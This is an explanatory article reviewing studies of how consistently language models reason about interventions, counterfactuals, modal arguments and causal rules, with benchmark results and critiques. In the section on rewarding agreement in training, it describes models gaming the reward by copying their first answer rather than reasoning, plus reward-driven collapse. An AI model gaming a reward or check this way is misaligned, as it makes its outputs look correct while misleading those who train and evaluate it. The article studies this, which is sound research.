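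A later intervention on a variable replaces an earlier one. *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* (2026) proves that, in loop-free models, a series of interventions has the same result as a single intervention that sets each targeted variable to the last value it was given. So setting S to 15 and then to 10 is the same as setting it to 10. But S was 10 to begin with, and by composition, setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else. O therefore has to be 25, as in the first answer. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) notes that statisticians call this use of composition "consistency". That sense of the word is unrelated to whether a language model's answers agree.

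The argument assumes that both interventions are on the same variable at the same time. If a farmer switches an irrigation pump off for all of May and back on in June, the crop may still be dead. The pump's state in May and its state in June are different variables, so the second intervention doesn't replace the first. A tester therefore has to word the third question as a correction to the premise, not as a later event.

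This requirement is easy to confuse with the reversibility axiom, which concerns two variables that might affect each other and rules out multiple solutions in models with feedback. This is partly because Monteiro and colleagues use "reversibility" for a measure that resembles the test by Lin and colleagues. Monteiro's group has a program change a feature of an image and change it back, then measures how far the result is from the original.

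The image program receives only the altered image when it has to reverse the change. If the change destroyed information, even a perfect program could not restore the original, so the measure is fair only when the original can be recovered from the altered image. A language model still has the facts of the original question when it answers the third one, so that answer should match the first, whatever the change was.

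### Consistency and accuracy on three tasks

Lin and colleagues tested compressed versions of six small open models: Microsoft's Phi-4 and Phi-3.5 Mini, two Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and two Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion. The results are therefore weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. Besides GSM8K, they used CruxEval, which asks for the input or output of short Python functions, and MATH, a set of competition problems.

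They present the rates for each model as points on a chart and describe the pattern in words.

| Task | Accuracy compared with consistency |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | Accuracy higher for most models |
| CruxEval | Consistency generally higher, and much higher only for the two Llama models |
| MATH | Both low for all models |

Lin and colleagues infer that the models had memorised much of GSM8K and so could answer correctly without the reasoning needed to change a premise and then restore it. They suggest that memorisation has inflated accuracy less on CruxEval.

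The pattern may simply reflect that CruxEval is harder for these models than GSM8K. Suppose a model's first and third answers match 75 percent of the time on both tasks, but it gets 90 percent of GSM8K right and 50 percent of CruxEval. Its accuracy would be higher than its consistency on GSM8K and lower on CruxEval.

A more useful baseline would be how often a model gives the same answer when the question is repeated unchanged. If two attempts at the original question agree 80 percent of the time, a consistency score of 78 percent means that changing and restoring the premise barely reduced agreement. Lin and colleagues could calculate this baseline because they asked each question twice to measure accuracy, counting an answer only if both attempts agreed, but they don't report it.

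The scoring may also have lowered the results on MATH. A program compared the answers character by character, so it could count 1/2 and 0.5 as different, and the competition problems in MATH often have answers with several equivalent forms.

### Failures without contradictions, and a pass with one

The responses printed by Lin and colleagues show a more basic problem. In one, Sophie has 62 toys: 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and a tube of bouncy balls. Phi-4 correctly answered that the tube held 14 balls. It then raised the total to 70 and correctly answered 22. For the third question, it restored the total to 62 but also changed the number of stuffed animals from 8 to 6, and answered 16.

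Phi-4 failed the test because it answered 16 instead of 14. The question it had written did not restore the original premises, but 16 is the correct answer to that question, so its three answers don't contradict each other.

Qwen3 8B did something similar with a problem about how many bottles of sunscreen to pack. It restored how often the traveller applied the sunscreen but also doubled the size of the bottles. It failed the test even though all three of its answers were right for the questions as worded.

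The opposite happened in a response from Llama 3.2 3B. In the problem, Randolph is 55, five years older than Sydney, and will reveal his age only if he is at least 63 years older than her. If not, the model should give his age as 0. Llama wrongly treated the condition as met and answered 55. It then changed the rule so that Randolph would give a random number if the condition wasn't met, and answered that his age could not be determined. For the third question, it reworded the same rule and answered 55.

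| Problem | Three answers | Result | Do the answers conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Televisions (Phi-4) | 25, 20, 25 | pass | no |
| Toys (Phi-4) | 14, 22, 16 | fail | no |
| Sunscreen (Qwen3 8B) | 4, 2, 2 | fail | no |
| Randolph's age (Llama 3.2 3B) | 55, cannot be determined, 55 | pass | yes |

The second and third questions put to Llama are the same, so its different answers to them contradict each other. The test missed this because it compares only the first answer with the third.

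Lin and colleagues count a failure to restore the premise as a failure of causal reasoning, because the model has not carried out the required intervention. This is reasonable to measure, but it isn't joint inconsistency. If a program wrote the second and third questions, any mismatch would be a real conflict between answers. *RE-IMAGINE*'s generator, which Lin and colleagues already used elsewhere in their study, could probably write these questions for school mathematics.

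### A model that ignores both changes

A language model that ignores the promotion and answers 25, 25 and 25 passes. A model that ignored every change in every question would get a perfect score if it always gave the same answer to the same original question.

The third answer can be worked out without the middle answer, because the later intervention replaces the earlier one. A model that answered 25, 3 and 25 would therefore pass the test too, although Lin and colleagues argue that the test checks the middle answer indirectly because the third answer depends on it.

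Monteiro and colleagues found the same weakness in their measures for images. They tested programs on pictures of coloured handwritten digits and included, for comparison, one that always returned the picture unchanged. It scored perfectly on composition and on the measure they call reversibility. But when the task was to change the digit, its picture showed the right digit only 10.5 percent of the time, about the rate expected by chance with ten digits.

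Another program drew a new picture with the requested features and ignored the original. It produced the right digit 97 percent of the time but did badly on the other two measures. Neither program can produce counterfactuals, but showing this requires both kinds of measure.

Wu, McConnell and Iriondo (2024), in *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference*, point out that an image model trained only to reproduce its input can learn to ignore the treatment it is supposed to apply.

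The missing check for a language model would be a test of effectiveness, the axiom that a variable takes whatever value an intervention gives it. After introducing the promotion, a tester could ask how many smart TVs the shop sold. The answer should be 15, and a model that ignored the promotion would answer 10. The tester could also compare the middle answer with one computed by a program. Requiring only that the middle answer differ from the first would be too crude, because some changes, such as a different brand of television, should not affect the answer.

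Other laws of intervention could provide more tests, but those tests would have the same problem. *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* also proves that repeating an intervention changes nothing, and that interventions on different variables give the same result in either order. Both laws require certain answers to be equal, so a model that gives the same answer to every question will satisfy them.

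### Sampling until the answers agree

Lin and colleagues also used the test as a filter. They discarded the response if the first and third answers differed, and had the model try again until the two answers matched. This took 3.97 attempts on average.

That average would be about the same if nine questions in ten passed at the first attempt and the tenth took 31, so it doesn't mean that about a quarter of responses passed.

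This kind of filter improves accuracy only if correct answers pass at a higher rate than wrong ones. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60 percent of the time, and that 80 percent of its correct answers pass but only 40 percent of its wrong ones do. Out of 100 answers, 48 correct and 16 wrong ones pass, so 75 percent of the accepted answers are correct.

The researchers tried it on altered problems from *RE-IMAGINE*, with these results:

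- **GSM8K with an added condition:** accuracy was substantially higher than with a direct question, or with a prompt that included two worked examples.
- **GSM8K with distracting information:** accuracy also rose substantially, except for the Qwen models, which did worse because the worked examples in the prompt seemed to disrupt their usual way of reasoning. Without the examples, the filter improved their scores too.
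- **CruxEval with a changed string:** the Llama models improved, but the others tended to get worse.

The filter added little or nothing to the benefit of worked examples on the original GSM8K, but it helped the Llama models and Phi-3.5 Mini on the original CruxEval.

The gains on the altered GSM8K problems are evidence that answers that pass the test are more likely to be right, at least on those problems. They are weaker evidence that the test improves causal reasoning, because the filter used about 12 answers per question (three per attempt), while the other methods used one. A fairer comparison would give the model 12 attempts at the original question and take the most common answer. Lin and colleagues discuss this method, known as self-consistency, but don't compare the filter with it.

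### Rewarding agreement in training

Lin and colleagues also used the test as a reward. They trained models on batches of test questions without showing them the correct answers, and rewarded responses whose first and third answers matched. On the altered GSM8K problems, this worked slightly better than the filter.

The obvious risk is that a model will learn to copy its first answer, since all three answers are in the same text and it can earn the reward by repeating the first one at the end. Lin and colleagues report this in the response about Randolph's age, which came from a model they deliberately trained for longer than usual. In the third step, the model reasoned that the rule called for a random number, then answered 55 again.

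That response is ambiguous, though, because the model had wrongly decided that Randolph met the condition. If he had met it, 55 would have been the right answer to the third question. A small model that misread the condition could have written the same thing without copying.

A response from Qwen3 8B, which had no such training, is at least as suggestive. While planning its answers to the sunscreen problem, the model settled on 4, 2 and 4 bottles. When its first attempt to restore the premise led to 2 bottles, it identified the mistake and revised the question until the answer was 4. Lin and colleagues see this as useful double-checking, which it may be, but the plan had already set the final answer at 4.

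Even without deliberate copying, an answer can influence later ones. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) placed a yes or no in a model's own previous turn and found that it shifted the model's answer to a different question. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that models are less likely to change their first answer when they can see it. Copying doesn't seem to explain this, because models changed their answer significantly more often when the answer shown was wrong. Scores from a single text are therefore probably too high, by an unknown amount.

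### Separate queries and early stopping

Lin and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is to ask the three questions separately and pass on only the answer from the previous step, so that the model's first answer isn't part of the input for the third question. They report no results for this method and recommend it only where shortcuts are a serious concern, because it takes more computation and makes training more complicated.

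The complication applies only to training. To measure consistency, a tester can remove the influence of the first answer by making three separate queries instead of one, which takes little extra work. Running the test both ways would also show how much of the agreement was due to that influence. But separate queries don't solve the problem of a model that ignores both changes, since it would still give the same answer each time.

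The other remedy is to stop training before the model learns the shortcut. The researchers normally trained for four passes through the data, and the response about Randolph came after five. That margin is narrow, and a single printed response can't show when copying began.

Experiments with a related reward suggest that the danger is real. In these, a model answers the same question many times and is rewarded for agreeing with the majority answer. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that accuracy improved at first but could collapse with extended training. The model then wrote essentially random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a small Qwen model improved on science questions for a while, then collapsed after 500 training steps. Only models specialised in mathematics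 avoided the collapse.

Such training can go wrong even without a collapse. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) explains that rewarding agreement favours the answer the model already prefers. If that answer is wrong, the correct one can disappear from the model's responses early in training, so stopping before a collapse may be too late.

Early stopping also requires a way to tell when to stop. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) studied a reward based on a model's evaluation of its own answers and found that accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. Stopping when accuracy on a separate set of questions began to fall could avoid the collapse, but did not remove the underlying weakness. Measuring accuracy also requires correct answers, and the main appeal of rewarding agreement was that it did not need them.

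Changing the third question would discourage a model from copying its first answer. In a randomly chosen half of the cases, the question could repeat the promotion instead of cancelling it, so that the third answer should match the second, 20, rather than the first. A model that always repeated its first answer as its third would lose the reward in about half of the cases where the promotion changes the answer. A model that answered 25 to all three questions would still get the reward, unless the reward also required a correct second answer.

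## Contradictory verdicts on arguments with "if", "must" and "might"

A language model can also contradict itself about which arguments are valid, because accepting some arguments commits it to accepting others. Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024), in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked 29 models, all from 2024 or earlier, to judge 20 patterns of argument with words such as "if", "must" and "might". Even the GPT-4 models, which did very well on the simple patterns, gave verdicts that cannot all be right.

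Four of the simple patterns appear in most introductory logic courses. Suppose that if a certain shop is open, its lights are on.

| Pattern | Example | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | The shop is open, so its lights are on. | yes |
| Modus tollens | The lights are off, so the shop is closed. | yes |
| Affirming the consequent | The lights are on, so the shop is open. | no |
| Denying the antecedent | The shop is closed, so its lights are off. | no |

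The last two fail because a cleaner might have the lights on after closing time.

Each pattern had 20 questions. A typical question gives the premises "If Mary was at the wedding, then Sue was at the wedding" and "Sue was not at the wedding", then asks whether we can infer that Mary was not there. One prompt told the model to answer only yes or no. Another added worked examples of other kinds of argument, which made little difference. A third told the model to think step by step, which raised the scores of the GPT-4 models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus to at least 98.6 percent on simple patterns. Older models did much worse. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 56 percent with the yes-or-no prompt and 67 percent with step-by-step reasoning.

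An earlier version of the study, by Holliday and Mandelkern (2024), covered a dozen models. Some small models usually avoided affirming the consequent, which is invalid, but they also rejected modus ponens, which is valid. They may just have been biased toward answering no, so valid and invalid arguments need separate scores. Replacing "infer" with "deduce" or "conclude" hardly changed the results.

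### The contradiction about Fido

The more interesting patterns combine "or" or "if" with "must" and "might". Suppose we know that Fido the dog is either inside or in the garden, but not which. We can then say that either Fido is inside or he must be in the garden. The GPT-4 models tended to give the verdicts below on arguments of each form.

1. **Accepted:** Fido might not be in the garden. So it's not the case that he must be in the garden.
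2. **Accepted:** Either Fido is inside or he must be in the garden. It's not the case that he must be in the garden. So he is inside.
3. **Rejected:** Either Fido is inside or he must be in the garden. He might not be in the garden. So he is inside.

One premise of the rejected argument is that Fido might not be in the garden. By the first verdict, it follows that it's not the case that he must be there. That conclusion and the "either" premise are the premises of the second argument, which concludes that Fido is inside. A model that accepts the first two arguments therefore contradicts itself if it rejects the third.

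According to Holliday and colleagues, people would reject both the second and third arguments. If we don't know where Fido is, it isn't true that he must be in the garden, but that doesn't tell us he is inside. Some experts dispute whether the second argument is invalid, but the contradiction doesn't depend on who is right. A model could remove it by rejecting the second argument or by accepting the third.

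Many of the models made the same mistake with "if". They accepted the conclusion that Mary wasn't at the wedding when the premises were "If Mary was at the wedding, then Sue must have been" and "It's not the case that Sue must have been", but rejected it when the second premise was that Sue might not have been there.

Holliday and colleagues suggest that the models overgeneralise from simple arguments. The second argument about Fido has the familiar form "A or B; not B; so A". The third lacks the word "not" in the expected place, so a model that relies on the visible form will treat it differently.

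Random variation is unlikely to explain the contradiction, because in the earlier version of the study GPT-4 almost never changed its answer when a question was repeated. The contradiction also appeared with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers then put all three questions to the leading models in the same conversation. The answers were still inconsistent much of the time, at rates that varied widely with the order of the questions. They present these rates only as charts.

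Random guessing would produce fewer contradictions. Only one of the eight possible sets of yes-or-no answers to the three questions is contradictory (yes, yes, no), so a model that guessed at random would contradict itself 12.5 percent of the time. A model that accepted every argument would never contradict itself.

More charitably, the models may read "It's not the case that Fido must be in the garden" as a clumsy way of saying that he isn't there. The second argument would then be valid, but the first would not, because the fact that Fido might not be in the garden doesn't mean that he isn't. A model that accepts both arguments has changed its reading of the same sentence between questions.

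### Whether people would do any better

We can't conclude that language models are more inconsistent than people about such arguments, because the study had no human participants. Its "human judgments" are those reported by philosophers, logicians and linguists, and Holliday and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary people might make similar mistakes. The three verdicts about Fido would still be contradictory if most people gave them.

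People's verdicts on other arguments can change when a premise is added. *Conditionals, Context, and the Suppression Effect* describes a 1989 experiment by Ruth Byrne about a student who will study late in the library if she has an essay to write. Almost everyone agreed that if she has an essay, she will study late. When Byrne added the premise "If the library stays open, she will study late in the library", only 38 percent still agreed.

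By the rules of logic, an extra premise can't make a valid argument invalid. But the participants had good reason to hesitate, because the new premise suggests that the library might be closed, which casts doubt on the original premise.

Bonnefon and Villejoubert, in *Modus Tollens, Modus Shmollens*, found that people also use clues about why someone is speaking. Participants learned that if a soup tastes of garlic, there is garlic in it, and that Carole tells Didier there is no garlic in the soup. Most concluded that the soup tastes of garlic, presumably because Carole would otherwise have little reason to deny that there is garlic in it.

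Language models may have learned similar habits from human writing, so a fair comparison would require asking people the three Fido questions in the same words. *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance (2025)* compares people and models on other arguments about what is possible.

Holliday and colleagues found a larger gap between models and expert judgment on an argument about basketball. Suppose the Lakers have a 70 percent chance of winning a championship, the Warriors 25 percent and the Celtics 5 percent. It is certain that if the Warriors don't win, then if the Lakers don't win, the Celtics will. It is also likely (75 percent) that the Warriors won't win. Does it follow that if the Lakers don't win, the Celtics probably will?

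The conclusion doesn't follow, because in the 30 percent of cases where the Lakers lose, the Celtics win only one time in six. But the models that did best on the other patterns all said it did when they had to answer immediately. Step-by-step reasoning helped substantially, though most of them still accepted the argument surprisingly often.

Answering yes here is correct on one reading of "if", and it is not a self-contradiction. Textbook logic uses the material conditional, under which "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false or B is true. "If the Lakers don't win, the Celtics will" would then mean only that either the Lakers or the Celtics win, which has a probability of 75 percent.

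Most experts reject the material conditional as an account of ordinary "if", although *In Defence of the Material Conditional (2026)* argues that its apparent absurdities come from misreading the sentences. Researchers therefore have to choose a theory of "if" before marking answers about conditionals. Comparing a model's verdicts with each other requires fewer such choices.

### Newer models

No published study appears to have rerun the 2024 questions on models from 2025 or 2026. In the closest follow-up, *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) tested 29 models on 13 patterns with "probably", "might" and "must", such as whether someone who will probably be at a party might be there. They turned off or minimized reasoning wherever the model allowed it.

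Only nine models scored above 50 percent both when the correct answer was yes and when it was no. Many of the others were strongly biased toward one answer. Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, answered yes to 99.7 percent of straightforward questions about valid arguments and to 84 percent of the negated versions, such as "Is it false that …?". Many of its answers to the paired questions must therefore contradict each other.

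The strongest models did better on questions without negation. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted 89 percent of the valid arguments and rejected 87 percent of the invalid ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 99 and 65 percent.

In the most striking result, Sonnet 4.6 was right 78.5 percent of the time when the question began with "Is it incorrect that" or "Is it invalid to conclude that", but only 17.5 percent when it began with "Is it not correct that" or "Is it not valid to conclude that". Hasan and colleagues treat the two forms as equivalent, but they acknowledge that the second is ambiguous and suggest that this confuses the models.

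Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 seem to have answered the "not correct" questions in their usual sense, while the answer key used the literal one, so Sonnet's answers may not be a sign of confusion. In ordinary English, people usually answer yes to "Is it not correct that she left?" if she did leave. If we mark the answers by that reading, Sonnet's score becomes 82.5 percent, slightly higher than with "incorrect". Opus's score rises from 21 to 79 percent, about the same as its 78 percent with "incorrect".

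Logicians analyse "must" and "might" in terms of possible situations, called worlds, and rules about which worlds are accessible from which. An argument can be valid under one rule and invalid under another. Andrieu and Sileo (2026), in *Same Formulas, Different Semantics*, tested whether models change their verdicts accordingly.

The worlds can be pictured as towns and accessibility as roads between them. If an alarm is sounding in your town and every road is two-way, then every town you can reach directly has a road back to a town where an alarm is sounding. If some roads are one-way, there may be no such road. The test contained 160 pairs of problems in which the argument stayed the same but a change of rule reversed the correct verdict. A model got credit for a pair only if both its verdicts were right.

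| Model | Pairs correct (%) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, with reasoning | 88.1 |

Random guessing would score 25 percent, and a model that always ignored the rule would score zero. DeepSeek V4 Flash's score rose from near zero to 88 percent when it could reason before answering, with the same prompts. Claude Sonnet 5's score also understates its logical ability, because many of its responses weren't in the required format. When both answers in a pair were readable, it got 90 percent of the pairs right.

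Unlike the 2024 study, this test measures agreement with a supplied rule, and the mistake is to give the same verdict twice. The results make it plausible that current models with reasoning would avoid the contradiction about Fido, but GPT-4 still contradicted itself when reasoning step by step, so this would need to be tested.

### "If it did" and "if it had"

The conditionals in the questions printed in the 2024 study are indicative ("If Mary was at the wedding, then Sue was at the wedding") rather than counterfactual ("If Mary had been at the wedding, Sue would have been").

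The difference between indicative and counterfactual conditionals matters for causal reasoning. Suppose there was a fire in a kitchen. The indicative "If the toaster didn't start the fire, something else did" is clearly true, because we know there was a fire, so we look for another cause. The counterfactual "If the toaster hadn't started the fire, something else would have" is probably false, because if we imagine removing that cause, there probably would have been no fire at all.

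In the arguments about where Fido is, "must" and "might" concern what someone knows. A model could get these words wrong and still reason well about interventions, so contradictory verdicts on these arguments are only indirect evidence about counterfactuals.

Another pattern, strengthening the antecedent, adds a condition to the "if" part of a sentence. "If the match is struck, it will light" doesn't imply that the match will light if it is struck and has been soaked in water. The models in the 2024 study mostly rejected such inferences, as people do. However, the researchers chose examples in which the inference obviously fails, so a model might reject it just because it knows that wet matches don't light.

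Researchers also differ on which answers they count as correct. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) presents the inference about the soaked match as a strict logical rule. A test based on that rule would mark the sensible answer wrong.

The inference fails with "would" because striking a match and striking a soaked match are different interventions. Adding "and kept dry" would be valid by the composition axiom if a struck match would have been dry anyway.

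Chaining counterfactuals can also fail. Suppose Ann caught her train. If she had missed it, she would have driven. If she had driven, she would have left home at the usual time and so arrived early. But if she had missed the train, she would have arrived late, because she would have lost half an hour before driving.

No published study appears to have tested whether language models accept these patterns with "would". Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, used counterfactual sentences, but they measured which continuations five older models predicted, not which arguments the models accepted. The models could set aside real-world knowledge to follow a counterfactual premise, but most seemed to rely largely on simple word cues to do so. Only GPT-3 was sensitive to finer points of counterfactual language, and word associations also affected its predictions.

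A counterfactual version of the Fido test would be easy to write. In the philosopher David Lewis's theory, which *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics (2023)* sets out, "would" and "might" are linked in the same way as "must" and "might". "Had the pump been off, the crop would have died" is true exactly when "Had the pump been off, the crop might not have died" is false. A model that accepts both sentences contradicts itself by this standard, and a tester can detect the contradiction without knowing anything about the crop.

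The same test works for impossible suppositions, such as 10 being divisible by 3. In Lewis's theory, every "would" statement about such a case is true and every "might" statement is false. A model therefore still contradicts itself if it accepts both "If 10 were divisible by 3, it would be divisible by 6" and "If 10 were divisible by 3, it might not be divisible by 6".

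## Writing one causal model instead of answering question by question

A language model can write down one complete set of causal rules and let a program compute every answer from them, instead of answering each causal question separately. If the rules contain no loops and the program applies them correctly, the answers cannot contradict each other, because they all come from the same causal model, though the rules themselves can still be wrong.

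In the earlier example, a language model answers that 70 percent of patients would recover if everyone took a drug, 40 percent would recover if nobody did, and 20 percent would recover only with the drug. To write rules for this drug, the model has to state what share of patients belongs to each of four types.

| | Recover either way | Only with the drug | Only without it | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
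| Implied by the three answers | 50 | 20 | −10 | 40 |
| One repair | 40 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Another repair | 10 | 60 | 30 | 0 |

A program would reject the first row, because no group of patients can have a negative size. Both repairs keep the 70 and the 40 and change the 20. The language model could also keep the 20 and lower the 70 to 60. Writing rules forces the model to change at least one answer, but not necessarily a wrong one.

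The guarantee covers only what the program does. The language model still has to translate each question into a query, and the answers can conflict if it interprets "had the pump been off" as a power cut in one question and as a flipped switch in the next. For counterfactuals, the program also has to infer the background factors from what was observed (abduction) instead of drawing new ones at random.

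### Working out the rules from experiments

*ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) tested whether language models can find the rules of a causal model from evidence. The test has 1,300 items, 800 of them variations on the same 100 causal models. Each causal model has six to ten yes-or-no variables. Three are roots, which have no causes among the others, and the rest follow rules built from "not", "and", "or", "xor" and "iff" (if and only if).

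In the main versions, the language model is given 8 to 11 tables of 10 to 12 cases each, recorded under various interventions or none. It must write a rule for every variable that isn't a root. A program then recomputes each table by copying the roots, holding fixed any variables the intervention fixed, and computing everything else from the submitted rules. The score depends only on the computed values, so differently worded rules that always give the same values score the same.

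Eight more tables, which the language model never sees, test the rules on new interventions. Suppose a crop survives only if the soil is both wet and fertilised. If the soil was fertilised in every visible case, the rule "survives if wet" fits them all but fails when an intervention withholds the fertiliser.

Two conventional programs attempted the same items. One used bnlearn, a statistical toolkit, to propose causes for each variable and then looked for rules that fit. The other searched directly for rules that fit every table. The table below gives results as percentages of items, with 250 items in each half.

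| | Order given: fits all the evidence | Order given: also predicts all new tables | Order hidden: fits all the evidence | Order hidden: also predicts all new tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 61.2 | 34.4 | 62.8 | 29.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.0 | 29.2 | 41.6 | 16.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.2 | 26.0 | 18.4 | 12.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.0 | 15.2 | 29.6 | 9.6 |
| bnlearn and rule fitting | 99.6 | 59.6 | 99.6 | 62.0 |
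| Direct search | 98.0 | 59.6 | 90.0 | 53.6 |

The conventional programs nearly always found rules that fit the evidence, but about 40 percent of those rule sets failed on at least one new table. With the causal order given, 44 percent of the GPT-5.4 rule sets that fit the evidence also failed on at least one. The rule sets that failed are wrong even though they contain no contradictions and agree with everything observed. Passing all eight new tables doesn't prove that the rules are right either. With the order hidden, GPT-5.4 passed all eight in 29 percent of items, but all its rules were correct in only 19 percent.

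To measure how much of the failure was due to too little evidence, Batzoglou added tables to 100 of the problems until no known rival set of rules fit. Every rule set from a language model that fit the expanded evidence also predicted all the new tables used for testing. But GPT-5.4 found such a rule set in only 53 percent of items with the order given and 43 percent with it hidden, while the conventional programs found one in 95 to 100 percent. The language models' main difficulty was therefore finding rules that fit the evidence.

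The models often came close to a correct answer. With the order hidden, 69 percent of GPT-5.4's individual rules were correct, but each item needs three to seven rules, and one mistake can be enough to fail it. When the items also hid which variables were roots, the share of items where GPT-5.4's answer fit the evidence fell from 62 to 8 percent on the same causal models.

The language models could not run code, so they had to check their rules against roughly a hundred cases by reasoning alone. A model with access to code could test its rules before submitting them, or write a search like the conventional ones, so the scores probably understate what the approach can achieve in practice.

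The sample evidence that Batzoglou prints is contradictory. In one case with no intervention, X1 is 0, X2 and X3 are 1, and X4 is 0. In the next table, an intervention sets X3 to 1, the value it already had, and X4 becomes 1 although X1 and X2 have not changed. This breaks composition, so no rules could fit both tables. The sample has only five variables, so it is probably an illustration and not a real item. Such errors cannot be common in the test itself, because the conventional programs fitted nearly every item.

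### Applying rules without running them

A language model that has the right rules still benefits from a program to apply them. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) gave language models the rules and asked them to work out the consequences of interventions and counterfactual changes. GPT-5 had written the rules as short Python programs with up to ten variables. Some were about medicine, and others used meaningless four-letter names. An answer was marked right only if it gave the correct value of every variable.

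| | Meaningless names (% correct) | Medical (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B before training | 14.7 | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B after training | 39.2 | 31.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.7 | 60.9 |

The answer key comes from executing the same code, so a model that could run it could in principle have answered every question correctly.

The training used only programs with meaningless names. Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, attempted questions about programs with two variables, then four, six and eight, and at each stage it trained on its own correct solutions. The improvement carried over to medical rules written in English, where average accuracy rose from 12 to 31 percent. Training on English descriptions with meaningless names raised it only to 19 percent, and training on code and then English raised it to 34. Even after training on code, the model's accuracy on the English questions fell from 54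 percent with one variable to 16 percent with ten.

Transfer to outside material was weaker. On three published causal networks, accuracy rose by 4.5 to 11.5 points but never exceeded 16 percent. On problems based on GSM8K, it rose from 23 to 36 percent for counterfactuals but only from 14 to 16 percent for interventions.

Counterfactual questions should be harder because they require abduction first. But they also supply observed values, many of which stay the same after the hypothetical change, so part of the gain could come from copying those values more accurately.

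### Different rules on each attempt

People who ask about the real world often supply neither rules nor tables of experiments. Yamaoka, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Linear-LLM-SCM*, tested whether language models can write rules from their own knowledge. They took seven published causal graphs, on subjects such as muscle wasting, household spending and stock prices, and gave the models the arrows and a description of each variable, but no data. For each variable, the model wrote an equation such as

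Y = b₀ + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂

where the coefficient b₁ is the change in Y when X₁ rises by one unit. Each model did this 25 times per graph, with random sampling turned off.

The equations from the three larger models still varied from run to run, possibly because of hardware or software at the companies hosting them. One score counts the variables for which a model ranks the effects of their causes in the published order. On the muscle-wasting graph, GPT-5.4's average score implies that it matched the order for one variable in 16 runs and for none in the other 9. Llama 3.3 70B matched it in 11 runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash in all 25. Llama 3.1 8B got the same scores in every run but never matched the order. On the food security graph, GPT-5.4 did well in 24 of 25 runs and Gemini in only about half.

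The published coefficients come from particular datasets, so a model whose answers differ from them is not always wrong about the world. Inconsistency between runs is easier to interpret, because if the model ranks two effects in opposite orders in two runs, the two equations cannot both be right about the same population.

Yamaoka and colleagues also added a false arrow to the spending graph in four different places. The coefficients from Gemini 2.5 Flash moved further from the published ones each time, as one might expect, but those from GPT-5.4 moved closer all four times. GPT-5.4's improvement is hard to attribute to causal knowledge, because the false arrow made the graph less accurate. One equation with reversed effects in the original runs could account for most of the difference.

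In another test, they restated concentrations in nanomoles per litre instead of micromoles, which sometimes improved the scores. If a cause and its effect both change units in this way, the coefficient between them should stay the same.

The procedure includes its own consistency check. If extreme values of the causes would together push the effect outside its permitted range, the procedure rejects the equation and prompts the model to try again. This can reject a correct equation when those extremes never occur together in reality.

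A language model's attempts to write a causal model vary even when a document states the rules. Astorga and colleagues had a small Qwen model convert the NIH Stroke Scale, which scores the severity of a stroke, into code 100 times. Twenty attempts passed the checks and had the right causal structure when the model wrote the whole program at once, compared with 52 when it added one variable at a time.

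A language model that writes new rules in every conversation will therefore be consistent within each conversation but may contradict itself between them. Saving one set of rules and reusing it removes those contradictions but repeats any mistake in the rules. Someone who saved the muscle-wasting equations from a single run of GPT-5.4 would have had a 9 in 25 chance of keeping a set that matched none of the published orderings.

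### When several sets of rules fit

The two repairs to the drug answers agree on every trial result, yet one implies that 30 percent of patients would recover only with the drug and the other implies 60 percent. *Quantum oracles give an advantage for identifying classical counterfactuals* (2025) explains that they can differ because four shares that must add up to 100 percent include three independent numbers, and a trial determines only two of them.

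*Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (2022) gives a formula for what remains open. Let λ be the share of patients who would not recover either way. The share whose outcome would have been different under the other treatment is then

P(no recovery without the drug) + P(no recovery with it) − 2λ

Here that is 0.6 + 0.3 − 2λ. Since λ can be anything from 0 to 0.3, the drug could make a difference to anywhere from 30 to 90 percent of patients. A program computes one figure from whichever λ the language model happened to write. The program's other answers will all agree with that figure, which can make an arbitrary choice of λ look well supported.

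*ReplaySCM* avoids this ambiguity because its tables record every root variable and its rules are deterministic, so the correct rules also determine the counterfactuals. *CauSim* uses programs with unrecorded background factors and accepts any outcome compatible with the evidence.

Suppose a drug cures everyone, and untreated patients recover only if they are immune. A treated patient recovers, and nobody knows whether the patient was immune, so either answer to whether the patient would have recovered without the drug counts as correct. This is fair to each answer separately, but a language model could give different answers on different occasions and be marked correct each time. The model also has to state the missing background factors, so a tester could catch the conflict by comparing what it assumed about immunity each time.

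Sometimes the outcome does reveal the missing factor. In *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025), the language model sees code but not the value of a random variable that decides which branch runs. It has to infer that value before making a counterfactual prediction. To answer such a question well, the model has to recognise whether the evidence leaves one possibility or several.

A lemma in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) shows that the evidence doesn't settle a question if two sets of rules fit that evidence but give different answers. After writing its rules, a language model could therefore look for a second set that fits the evidence but gives a different answer, to check whether the question is settled.

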